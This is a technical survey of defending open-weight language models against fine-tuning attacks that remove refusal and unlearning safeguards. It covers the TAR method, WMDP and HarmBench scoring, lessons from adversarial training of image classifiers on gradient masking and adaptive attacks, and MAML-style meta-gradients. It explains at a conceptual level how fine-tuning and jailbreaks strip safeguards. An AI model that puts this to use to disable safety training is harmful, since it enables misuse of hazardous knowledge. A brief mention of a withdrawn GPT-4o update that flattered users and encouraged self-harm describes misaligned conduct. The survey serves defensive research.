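# Training language models against simulated fine-tuning attacks

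## Open weights, fine-tuning attacks and the idea of training against them

A language model's behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called its weights. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send text to the model and get text back. Others publish the weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Models released this way are called open-weight models. Both kinds of developer train safeguards into their models, for example so that a model refuses certain requests or lacks certain knowledge. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further, and a short run of training on the right examples usually removes the safeguard.

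One proposed defense against fine-tuning attacks is for the developer to run many short attacks on its own model before release. After each one, the developer adjusts the starting weights in the direction that would have made the attack less effective. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a model trained with their version of this method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), withstood hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Other researchers have disputed how far that result holds.

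### What fine-tuning does to a safeguard

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model that Tamirisa and colleagues defended, has about eight billion weights. Given some text, it uses them to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss measures how bad the prediction was. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. A model that gave equal probability to all 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary would have a loss of about 11.8. A loss much above that means the model is confidently wrong and does worse than uniform guessing.

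The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. A gradient step moves every weight a small distance the other way:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Pre-training repeats this over trillions of tokens of general text. Fine-tuning is the same operation, started from the pre-trained weights and run on far less data, which is usually narrow in subject.

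A developer normally installs a safeguard by fine-tuning too. This makes a modest change to the weights, and further gradient steps can change them again, since no part of the downloaded file is locked. An attacker who wants a compliant model collects examples of compliance and trains the model on them. The safeguarded model has a high loss on these examples because the developer trained it to, and following the gradient lowers that loss. The attacker doesn't need to know which of the eight billion weights hold the safeguard, and mostly doesn't need to teach the model anything, since it already learned the knowledge in pre-training.

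A fine-tuning attack is further training of a released model to remove its safeguards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that dozens of fine-tuning steps have consistently been enough to undo even state-of-the-art safety training and unlearning (training meant to delete knowledge). They also count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

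### The threat model

A company that serves a model from its own machines can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and close accounts. It can also withdraw a bad version, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over three million downloads a month, which nobody can withdraw. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that moderation, monitoring and access controls no longer apply once the weights are released, and that safeguards in the weights themselves are among the few defenses left. They call such a safeguard durable if an attacker who modifies the weights cannot remove it or finds it significantly harder to remove.

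The defender acts first and only once, adding a safeguard $G$ to a model with weights $\theta$ and publishing the result, $\theta_G$. The attacker can then read and change any of the published weights, limited only by compute. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that the attacker will not use a significant fraction of the compute that pre-training took, because anyone with that much could train a model without safeguards and would have no use for this one.

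That leaves a very wide range below the limit, and the attacks in experiments are near the bottom of it. Tamirisa and colleagues give 500 fine-tuning steps as their example of a reasonable budget. Casper and colleagues object that even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they consider it an open question whether developers can build in enough resistance to be a meaningful barrier. Qi and colleagues defend a narrow bound by comparing it to the certification of household safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe holds for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools. Such a rating is useful as long as nobody takes it to mean that the safe cannot be opened.

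The threat model also leaves out whole classes of attack. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a safeguard without changing the weights. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that this omission matters a good deal, because a user who runs the model at home can manipulate its prompts or internal representations much more easily than they can fine-tune it. A model that passes every fine-tuning test could still be vulnerable to these attacks.

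### The defender's problem in one formula

Everything the attacker does to the weights can go into one function, which takes the released weights and returns the attacked ones:

$$\theta'_G = \text{attack}(\theta_G)$$

For a fine-tuning attack, the function is a chain of gradient steps. It starts at $w_0 = \theta_G$, applies $w_{j+1} = w_j - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{att}}(w_j)$ for $k$ steps, and returns $w_k$. Here $L_{\text{att}}$ is the attacker's loss on the attacker's data, and $k$ is the attack length. Changing the data, step size or length gives a different function, so the defender faces a large set of attacks.

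A safeguard is tamper-resistant, in the definition of Tamirisa and colleagues, if the attacked weights still score well on safety across a broad range of strong attacks. Taken alone, that is easy to achieve. Overwrite the weights with noise and no short attack will recover anything, but then the model is useless to everyone. The defender therefore needs a second term, and the problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\;\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim A_{\text{train}}}\Big[L_{\text{TR}}\big(\text{attack}(\theta);\,D_{\text{TR}}\big)\Big] \;+\; \lambda_{\text{retain}}\;L_{\text{retain}}\big(\theta;\,D_{\text{retain}}\big)$$

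The defender computes the tamper-resistance loss, $L_{\text{TR}}$, on the attacked weights, and it is low when the attack has failed. When the aim is to restrict knowledge, the data for this loss, $D_{\text{TR}}$, come from the forget set, which is text about what the model should not know. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over attacks drawn from $A_{\text{train}}$, the attacks the defender has chosen to simulate. $L_{\text{retain}}$ is low when the model still does well on the retain set, which is text about what it should still know. The two $\lambda$s are constants that set the trade-off between tamper resistance and performance on the retain set.

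Nobody can solve this in closed form for a model with billions of weights, so the defender trains in two nested loops. In the inner loop, the defender copies the current weights, draws an attack from $A_{\text{train}}$, and simulates it on the copy for a small number of steps, trying to restore the harmful ability. In the outer loop, the defender measures $L_{\text{TR}}$ on the attacked copy, discards the copy, and takes one gradient step on the original weights using both $L_{\text{TR}}$ and the retain loss. The process then repeats from the new weights. The outer step requires the meta-gradient, which is the gradient of the loss after the attack with respect to the weights before it. Computing it exactly means differentiating through every step of the attack, so practical methods approximate it.

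The first term is evaluated at $\text{attack}(\theta)$ and the second at $\theta$ itself, so the formula rewards the model's general ability before an attack but not afterwards. In the experiments of Tamirisa and colleagues, attacks that failed to recover the forbidden knowledge also left the model poor at everything else. They find this acceptable, because keeping the model useful is then the attacker's problem. They concede that the same could happen to an innocent user whose fine-tuning data accidentally include some forbidden material.

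The other feature of the formula is that it optimizes an average over known attacks, in the hope that resistance spreads to unknown ones. Whether it does has to be tested by experiment. A real attacker sees the released weights, picks whatever attack works rather than drawing at random from the defender's list, and can try again. Qi and colleagues separate the average-case question, whether an ordinary user will strip the safeguard by accident, from the worst-case question, whether any adversary can strip it on purpose. Most people who worry about open weights are worried about the worst case.

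### Refusing requests and restricting knowledge

Researchers have applied this scheme to two kinds of safeguards. One is refusal, where the model may well know the answer but has learned not to give it. Developers train refusal with examples or preference data (pairs of answers, one marked as better), and an attack succeeds when the model complies again.

Knowledge restriction aims to remove hazardous knowledge from the model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, proposed it mainly for models behind an interface, reasoning that a jailbroken model without that knowledge is of little use to a malicious user. Their method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), disturbs the model's internal activations on hazardous text and preserves them on harmless text. Knowledge restriction has a drawback that refusal does not, because much scientific knowledge is dual-use,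 above all in cybersecurity, and they accept that removing it may hurt defenders as much as attackers. Open weights are also a harder test than the one they had in mind, because an attacker can try to train the knowledge back in. Switching between the two safeguards changes only the tamper-resistance loss and the data in the formula.

### How researchers keep score

The usual measure of restricted knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, each with four options, so random guessing scores 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of over $200,000, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. Publishing questions about how to build weapons would itself be dangerous, so Li and colleagues asked instead about precursors to that knowledge,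 closely related topics and components of it.

The score is therefore a proxy. They note that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to put the pieces together in order, but argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help. That inference is reasonable unless the model has been trained to score low. Qi and colleagues found that methods meant to unlearn information often leave it in the model, where it is easy to recover, which is a good reason to attack a model before trusting its score.

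The significance of an attacker's gain also depends on the model's score before any defense. Tamirisa and colleagues measured undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 70.5% on the biology questions, 47.8% on chemistry and 46.4% on cybersecurity. That is about 45 points above chance in biology and a little over 20 in the other two subjects, so a ten-point gain for the attacker is a modest recovery in biology but nearly half of what could be recovered in chemistry or cybersecurity.

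To measure how much general knowledge a model keeps, researchers mostly use MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, again with four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at about 90%, and GPT-3 reached 43.9%. Tamirisa and colleagues leave out subjects close to the restricted one, and the undefended Llama model scores 67% to 68% on the rest. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) also pairs WMDP with MMLU but focuses on MMLU topics similar to biosecurity and cybersecurity, where unintended loss of knowledge should appear first. The choice of subjects can therefore change how much general knowledge a defense appears to remove.

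Refusal needs a different kind of test because the model's answers have to be read and judged. *HarmBench* (2024) is a standard collection of harmful requests and of methods for getting models to fulfil them. Its first evaluation covered 18 methods and 33 models. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026), a classifier trained to approximate human judgment decides whether the model complied. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that got a harmful answer, so lower is better. The "attack" in this term is a jailbreak prompt, not the fine-tuning itself, and researchers on tamper resistance measure the rate before and after the fine-tuning attack. For the ordinary refusal-trained Llama model, Tamirisa and colleagues measured 14.7% before fine-tuning attacks and 72.5% on average after them.

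The companion measure for usefulness is MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions whose answers another language model grades out of ten. The same Llama model scores 8.1.

Each of these numbers means little on its own. Suppose a developer starts from a model that scores 67% on MMLU and 70% on WMDP's biology questions, tries three defenses, and runs 25 different fine-tuning attacks on each defended model. The figures in this example are invented.

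| Model | MMLU, before attack | WMDP biology, before attack | WMDP biology, average after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 67% | 70% | 70% |
| Defense A | 65% | 30% | 64% |
| Defense B | 55% | 28% | 34% |
| Defense C | 26% | 25% | 25% |

Defense A has the best trade-off before the attack, removing nearly all of the forbidden knowledge while lowering MMLU by two points. But the attackers recovered 34 of the 40 points it removed, or 85%, so it is hardly a safeguard against anyone willing to fine-tune. Defense C, the model full of noise, has the best post-attack accuracy in the table but is useless because its MMLU score is also at chance. With Defense B, the attackers recovered only 6 of the 42 points removed, but B also lowers MMLU by 12 points for every user. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on what the developer fears and on what competing models offer.

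Even B's 34% average over the 25 attacks could hide some that succeeded. All 25 might have ended near 34%, which would be a solid result. Or 20 might have ended at 25%, the score expected from guessing, and the other five at 70%, with the knowledge fully recovered. In the second case, the model resists most attacks, but an attacker who tries a handful at random has a better than even chance of finding one that works.

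## 2014–2020: Adversarial training for image classifiers and its known failures

Simulating attacks during training was an established defense for image classifiers years before anyone tried it against fine-tuning. An image classifier is a network that takes a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier return the wrong label. The obvious remedy for these altered pictures, called adversarial examples, is to generate them during training and teach the network the right labels. By 2020 this remedy had a standard form that had survived serious attempts to break it. Many rival defenses had been broken, and the reasons they failed are relevant to any defense that simulates attacks.

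### From one attack step to many

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which makes an adversarial example in a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the picture as a list of pixel values, $y$ is the correct label, and $L$ is the classifier's loss. The gradient is with respect to the pixels, and the weights $\theta$ stay fixed. Taking the sign keeps only the direction in which each pixel must move to raise the loss, so every pixel moves by exactly $\varepsilon$. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and for color photographs researchers usually set $\varepsilon$ to 8, about 3% of the range.

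In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tried FGSM on an ordinary network that recognized handwritten digits. They allowed a much larger change, up to 30% of the range of pixel values, and accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4%.

Goodfellow and colleagues also trained networks on these pictures. But Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) recount in *Fast is better than free* that attackers soon replaced the one large step with several smaller ones, and the networks trained on single-step examples failed. Mądry and colleagues responded by writing down what the training ought to achieve:

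$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

$S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, usually all those that move no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. Researchers call this set a ball around the picture. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, a search for weights that keep this worst loss low on average over pictures drawn from the data $D$. If the worst loss in the ball is small, no permitted change makes the network misclassify the picture. The tamper-resistance formula has a similar form, but it averages over a list of attacks instead of taking the worst.

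Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a real network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point in the ball and repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size and $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has strayed too far back to the edge of the ball. After a few steps, the defender updates the weights on the attacked picture as if it were an ordinary training example.

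That update treats $\delta$ as fixed, although changing the weights would also change the best attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut. Because $\delta$ already maximizes the loss, the small shift in the best $\delta$ has no first-order effect on the loss. The theorem's conditions don't strictly hold for these networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

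A short attack might still miss a much worse perturbation elsewhere in the ball. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test pictures. The loss levelled off after a few steps, and the final values clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

Most of the later work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, where random guessing is right 10% of the time. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on it with a seven-step attack. The network had 56.1% accuracy against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

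### What it costs and where it stops

The same network scored 87.3% on unaltered pictures after adversarial training, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues argue that robust classification is harder because the classifier has to separate the whole balls around the data points, not just the points themselves, which takes a more complicated boundary. Larger networks did better under adversarial training. Some small networks that were accurate after ordinary training gave every picture the same label when trained against PGD.

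Adversarial training also protects mainly against the attack used in training. On handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply soon after the permitted change exceeded the one they had trained on. Training usually limits the largest change to any one pixel, but an attacker can instead be limited by the total change and concentrate it in a few pixels. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, cite work by Sharma and Chen in reporting that training only with the per-pixel limit gives limited robustness when the change is measured in other ways. The evidence is somewhat mixed, because the digit network of Mądry and colleagues did hold up well against attacks limited by total change.

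Multi-step adversarial training is also slow. A seven-step attack needs seven gradients for each image before the weight update, and Wong and colleagues measured the original CIFAR-10 training code at 4,966 minutes, or more than three days, on their hardware. These long training times made single-step training attractive again.

### Single-step training that suddenly collapses

Wong and colleagues found that FGSM training could work after all if each attack started from a random point in the ball, but that small changes to the recipe made it fail. All the networks below used a permitted change of 8 and the same modern speed-ups, and were tested against a 50-step PGD attack with ten random restarts.

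| Attack used in training | Accuracy, unaltered pictures | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8, from the picture itself | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 8, from a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 10, from a random point | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16, from a random point | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| Seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

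Accuracy on unaltered images does not show which networks have lost their robustness to adversarial attacks. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting because robustness drops suddenly to zero.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a model whose accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around the 23rd pass through the data. At the same time, its accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who tested only with FGSM would have seen accuracy double and missed that the model no longer resisted PGD.

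A single step finds the worst change in the ball only if the gradient is about the same everywhere in it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this by comparing the gradient at a picture with the gradient at a random point nearby, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. During the collapse, the value fell from 0.95 to 0.05. The loss had become so sharply curved around each picture that the single step no longer found a harmful change, even though harmful changes remained elsewhere in the ball.

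*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) had already explained why training against a single-step attack can fail. A network can reach a low loss because no small change to the image fools it, or because the attack has become bad at finding the changes that do. The training loss does not favor the robust network.

Wong and colleagues thought that random starts helped by exposing the network to changes throughout the ball, not only at its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting a ten-step attack to the corners, and the network trained against it was just as robust (50.64% against 50.48%). They concluded that a random start helps mainly by making the average perturbation smaller, which keeps a single gradient step fairly accurate. When the permitted change was 10 instead of 8, the robust accuracy of random-start training fell to 0%, and two-step training also collapsed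 at larger sizes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, a penalty that keeps nearby gradients aligned, prevented the collapse but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM.

The problem persists six years later. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) argues that earlier remedies don't adequately explain the mechanism, and *SORA* (2026) still uses plain FGSM training as a baseline for judging whether newer methods overcome the problem.

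### Defenses that only hide the gradient

Catastrophic overfitting is an accidental case of gradient masking, in which a defense leaves the attacker without a useful gradient but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations that were said to withstand an attacker who could see the whole network. Seven relied on gradient masking, and attacks designed to get around it broke six of those completely and one partially.

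One of the six, by Buckman and colleagues, encoded each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros, like a thermometer. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The code stays the same under small changes to the pixel and then jumps, so it has no usable gradient. Buckman and colleagues combined this encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues left the network unchanged but computed the gradient as if the encoding were smooth, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50%. The encoding did worse because it had weakened the attack that the network was trained against.

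Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of obfuscated gradients: a single-step attack beats a multi-step one, attacks that don't use the gradient beat those that do, random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, a larger permitted change doesn't help the attacker, or even an unlimited change doesn't always fool the network. They warned that the list might not catch every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that others were using it as a sufficient test anyway, and argued that passing it doesn't rule out obfuscated gradients.

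The two defenses that didn't mask gradients were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a closely related method. Their accuracy under attack was only 47% and 15%, respectively, but Athalye and colleagues could not push either defense below the accuracy its developers had claimed.

### Defenses that fall once the evaluator adapts

Researchers responded by calling for adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs with knowledge of the particular defense. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), almost no defense was tested this way in 2017, but nearly all were by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences, most of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks, and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one.

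Breaking these defenses often required no new ideas. One defense trained several networks to disagree with one another and had a reported accuracy of 48.4% against ten-step attacks. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size of a standard attack, which reduced accuracy to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250, then stopped falling as they added more. Although such a plateau normally suggests that an attack has found all it can, repeating the attack three times from different starting points reduced accuracy to 7%, and a different kind of attack on the remaining images reduced it to zero. Independent researchers later re-examined TAR's results in a similar way.

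Another defense combined adversarial training with a jagged function meant to make the gradient useless. Its developers claimed 50.0% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over many nearby points and reduced that accuracy to 0.16%, far below what ordinary adversarial training would have achieved.

Tramèr and colleagues expected one defense to survive their attacks because its developers seemed to have done everything right, but a better attack loss cut its accuracy from 30% to 11%. They concluded that adaptive evaluation can't be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses.

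### From pictures to weights

An attacker who alters an image can change its colors only slightly, because the change has to go unnoticed. This makes the set of attacks small and well defined, so training can target all of it. A fine-tuning attacker has no reason to stay near the starting weights, since any weights that make the model perform the harmful task are good enough.

That leaves compute as the only bound. Athalye and colleagues reject such bounds for images, arguing that robustness hasn't increased if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Their objection applies to a budget of 500 fine-tuning steps, but it would no longer be convincing if breaking a safeguard took nearly as much compute as pre-training a model.

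Attack length is a harder problem. Training against seven-step attacks was enough to make an image classifier robust because longer attacks did only slightly more damage. That was an experimental result for small balls in pixel space, and it doesn't show whether a short simulated fine-tuning attack can stand in for one of several thousand steps. Fine-tuning attacks also vary in their data. Robustness within one shape of ball transferred only partly to other shapes, which is a reason to test whether resistance to one dataset protects against another.

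Some of these lessons apply to language models without new experiments. The argument in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* doesn't depend on the inputs being images. Whenever a defender trains against an attack that takes little compute, a sufficiently flexible model can lower the loss by interfering with that attack, and a language model with eight billion weights is very flexible. A good score against the simulated attack is therefore weak evidence of safety. Adaptive testing is also still necessary, because attackers need only one method that works, whatever they modify.

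Gradient masking is less clearly a failure in a defense against fine-tuning. An image attacker can often get around a masked gradient by using a smooth substitute, because the harmful change to the image still exists. A fine-tuning attacker can also try other methods, but has to move the model's weights to values that perform the harmful task. A defense that slowed every method within an attacker's budget would therefore be useful even if the model kept the harmful knowledge, but the failure of one optimizer is not evidence that others will fail.

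Danskin's shortcut doesn't carry over to fine-tuning attacks. In the image setting, the attacker changes the image while the weights stay fixed, and both sides compete over the same loss. A fine-tuning attack begins at the defender's weights and changes them, so the defender can influence the result only through the choice of starting weights. That choice might hardly matter if the attacker trains for long enough. It can matter for shorter attacks, but to improve it the defender needs to know how a small change in the starting weights would alter the final weights many steps later.

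## 2017–2018: Meta-learning and the gradient through a fine-tuning run

By 2017 researchers could compute how the result of a short fine-tuning run depends on its starting weights. They wanted to find starting weights from which fine-tuning works unusually well. A defender, who wants fine-tuning to work badly, can use the same mathematics with the sign reversed, but also has to deal with the computation it requires and the shortcuts people used to reduce it.

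### A starting point that is easy to fine-tune

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the method now known as MAML. Their problem was few-shot learning, where a model has to learn a new task from a handful of examples. A typical task is to tell five kinds of object apart after seeing one labelled picture of each. Finn and colleagues trained on many such tasks. For each one they copied the weights, took one or a few gradient steps on the task's examples, and measured the loss of the adapted copy on new examples from the same task. They then updated the original weights to lower the adapted copy's loss. With one step per task, the objective is

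$$\min_\theta\; \sum_i L_i\big(\theta - \eta\,\nabla L_i(\theta)\big)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on task $i$ and $\eta$ is the step size, also called the learning rate. Nothing in the formula rewards good performance at $\theta$ itself. The starting weights can be bad at every task, provided that a single step makes them good at whichever task comes up.

Fitting sine waves shows why this differs from ordinary pre-training. Each task is a wave with its own height and phase, and the network sees only a few points on it. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) point out in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* that if the phases cover a full cycle, the average of all the waves is zero everywhere. A network trained on all of them learns a flat line, which doesn't help it fit any particular wave. The network that Finn and colleagues trained with MAML could fit a wave after seeing five points. When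 those points all came from one half of the range, it still got the other half roughly right. They had trained it to do well after one gradient step, but it kept improving with more.

MAML reached 48.7% accuracy at sorting photographs into five classes with one example of each, compared with 28.9% for a network that was trained normally and then fine-tuned. Guessing would give 20%. With five examples of each class, the scores were 63.1% and 49.8%.

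Finn and colleagues describe MAML as making the loss on new tasks very sensitive to small changes in the weights. A defender wants starting weights from which the loss on the harmful task stays high however the attacker updates them. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), which Finn co-wrote, explicitly connects MAML to this goal. MAML had shown that a network's weights before fine-tuning can encode how it behaves afterward, so a developer should also be able to encode a failure to adapt. In the tamper-resistance formula, if the defender's loss is simply minus the attacker's, the first term is MAML's objective with the sign flipped.

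### Differentiating through every step

The defender needs the meta-gradient, which requires backpropagating through all $k$ attack steps $w_{j+1} = w_j - \eta\nabla L_{\text{att}}(w_j)$ to the initial weights $w_0 = \theta$.

Suppose the defender shifts the start by a tiny amount $\delta$. The attacker's first step now begins somewhere else, and the gradient there is slightly different. To first order the gradient changes by $H_0\delta$, where $H_0$ is the Hessian of the attacker's loss at $w_0$. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and it records how each entry of the gradient changes when any weight moves. After one step the attacked weights have therefore shifted by

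$$\delta - \eta H_0\,\delta = (I - \eta H_0)\,\delta$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The next step multiplies this shift by $(I - \eta H_1)$, with the Hessian taken at $w_1$, and so on to the end. The effect on the defender's loss is the final shift multiplied by the gradient of $L_{\text{TR}}$ at the attacked weights. Collecting the terms, and using the fact that Hessians are symmetric, gives

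$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{TR}}(w_k) = (I - \eta H_0)(I - \eta H_1)\cdots(I - \eta H_{k-1})\;\nabla L_{\text{TR}}(w_k)$$

Nichol and colleagues derive the same product for MAML. The $I$ in each bracket carries the defender's shift forward unchanged. The $-\eta H_j$ accounts for how the shift changes the attacker's step $j$.

For eight billion weights, a Hessian would have about $6 \times 10^{19}$ entries, too many to store. But the formula only needs the product of a Hessian and a vector, and Finn and colleagues note that this takes just one extra backward pass through the network (the computation that yields an ordinary gradient). The defender starts with the gradient at the end of the attack and multiplies it by one bracket at a time, working back to the start.

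### What the defender has to store

Working backwards uses the Hessians in reverse order, from $H_{k-1}$ to $H_0$, and each depends on the weights at its step, so the defender must keep every intermediate copy of the model or be able to recreate it. *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (Shaban, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) compares the options. Storing everything takes $k$ copies of the weights, or about a terabyte for a 64-step attack on an eight-billion-weight model at two bytes per weight. Checkpointing stores roughly $\sqrt{k}$ copies and recomputes the others, which takes about twice the computing time. The defender can also carry the derivatives forward during the attack, which avoids the backward pass but requires storing a matrix as big as the Hessian, with one row for each starting weight and one column for each weight in the model.

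Truncation, in which the defender backpropagates through only the last few steps, takes less compute than all of these. Shaban and colleagues tested it on handwritten digit classification with half of the training labels wrong. The inner loop trained a classifier for 100 steps, and the outer loop learned how much weight to give each training example. Differentiating through only the last step gave 87.5% test accuracy, five steps gave 88.1%, and all 100 gave 88.3%. On a few-shot task with a 50-step inner loop, differentiating through the last ten steps did slightly better than differentiating through all fifty (96.3% against 95.8%) and took about a third of the time per update.

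These results don't carry over to a defender who is learning the *starting weights*. In the digit problem, the example weights affect every inner step, so the last few steps already contain information about them. The starting weights affect the attack only once, at step zero, so the full gradient has a single term, which runs back through all $k$ steps. Strictly truncating the backward pass removes that term and leaves the defender with a gradient of exactly zero.

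The theory behind truncation is also discouraging for a defender who works by choosing the starting weights. Shaban and colleagues prove that the error from truncation shrinks exponentially with the number of steps kept, if the inner loss curves upwards in every direction around the point where training ends. Under that condition, each step of gradient descent erases part of the influence of whatever came before, which would include the defender's choice of starting weights. Their experiments suggest that the condition is a real restriction, since the exponential decay disappeared when they removed a penalty that kept the inner weights near a central value. On one image-recognition problem, the gradient from the last step alone sometimes pointed more than 90 degrees away from the exact one.

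### FOMAML, Reptile and the straight-through estimator

Finn and colleagues also tried a much blunter simplification, now called first-order MAML or FOMAML. It treats every gradient the inner loop applies as a constant, which replaces each bracket $(I - \eta H_j)$ with $I$. The whole product disappears and leaves

$$g_{\text{first-order}} = \nabla L_{\text{TR}}(w_k)$$

The defender runs the attack, takes an ordinary gradient at the attacked weights, and applies it to the original weights, without needing to store the attack's intermediate weights.

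First-order MAML works surprisingly well for few-shot learning. On the photographs, it scored 48.1% with one example per class and 63.2% with five, against 48.7% and 63.1% for the exact version, and the network computations ran about a third faster. Finn and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the type of network they used is close to linear over short distances, so its second derivatives are often near zero. On handwritten characters from many alphabets, Nichol and colleagues report similar scores for the two versions in three of four settings, but in the hardest, with twenty classes and one example of each, the exact version scores 95.8% and the first-order version 89.4%.

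Nichol and colleagues also explain why ignoring second derivatives loses less than one might expect. Take an inner loop of one step and expand both gradients around the starting weights. Write $g_{\text{in}}$ and $H_{\text{in}}$ for the gradient and Hessian of the inner loss there, and $g_{\text{out}}$ and $H_{\text{out}}$ for those of the outer loss:

$$g_{\text{exact}} \approx g_{\text{out}} - \eta H_{\text{out}}\,g_{\text{in}} - \eta H_{\text{in}}\,g_{\text{out}}$$

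$$g_{\text{first-order}} \approx g_{\text{out}} - \eta H_{\text{out}}\,g_{\text{in}}$$

First-order MAML keeps one of the two curvature terms because it measures its gradient at the weights after fine-tuning, where the gradient already reflects some curvature. In few-shot learning, both losses use random batches from the same task, so the two terms are equal on average, and the first-order method keeps half of the curvature effect without computing second derivatives. This effect pushes the initial weights towards places where a step on one batch also helps on other batches from the same task, which makes learning from few examples work. The expansion is accurate only when the step size times the number of steps is small.

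Their own algorithm, Reptile, doesn't need a separate outer loss at all. It trains on a task for $k$ steps and then moves the starting weights part of the way towards the result:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon\,(w_k - \theta)$$

The displacement $w_k - \theta$ is minus $\eta$ times the sum of the inner-loop gradients, so Reptile uses that sum as the meta-gradient. With one inner step, it is identical to ordinary training on a mixture of tasks. With two or more, the later gradients also contain curvature terms, though in a smaller proportion than in FOMAML. Reptile did slightly better than MAML on the photographs (50.0% with one example per class) and worse on the twenty-character task (89.4%). A defender could run Reptile in reverse, stepping away from the attacked weights, but that update contains only gradients of the attacker's loss, so the defender could not include a tamper-resistance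 loss of their choosing.

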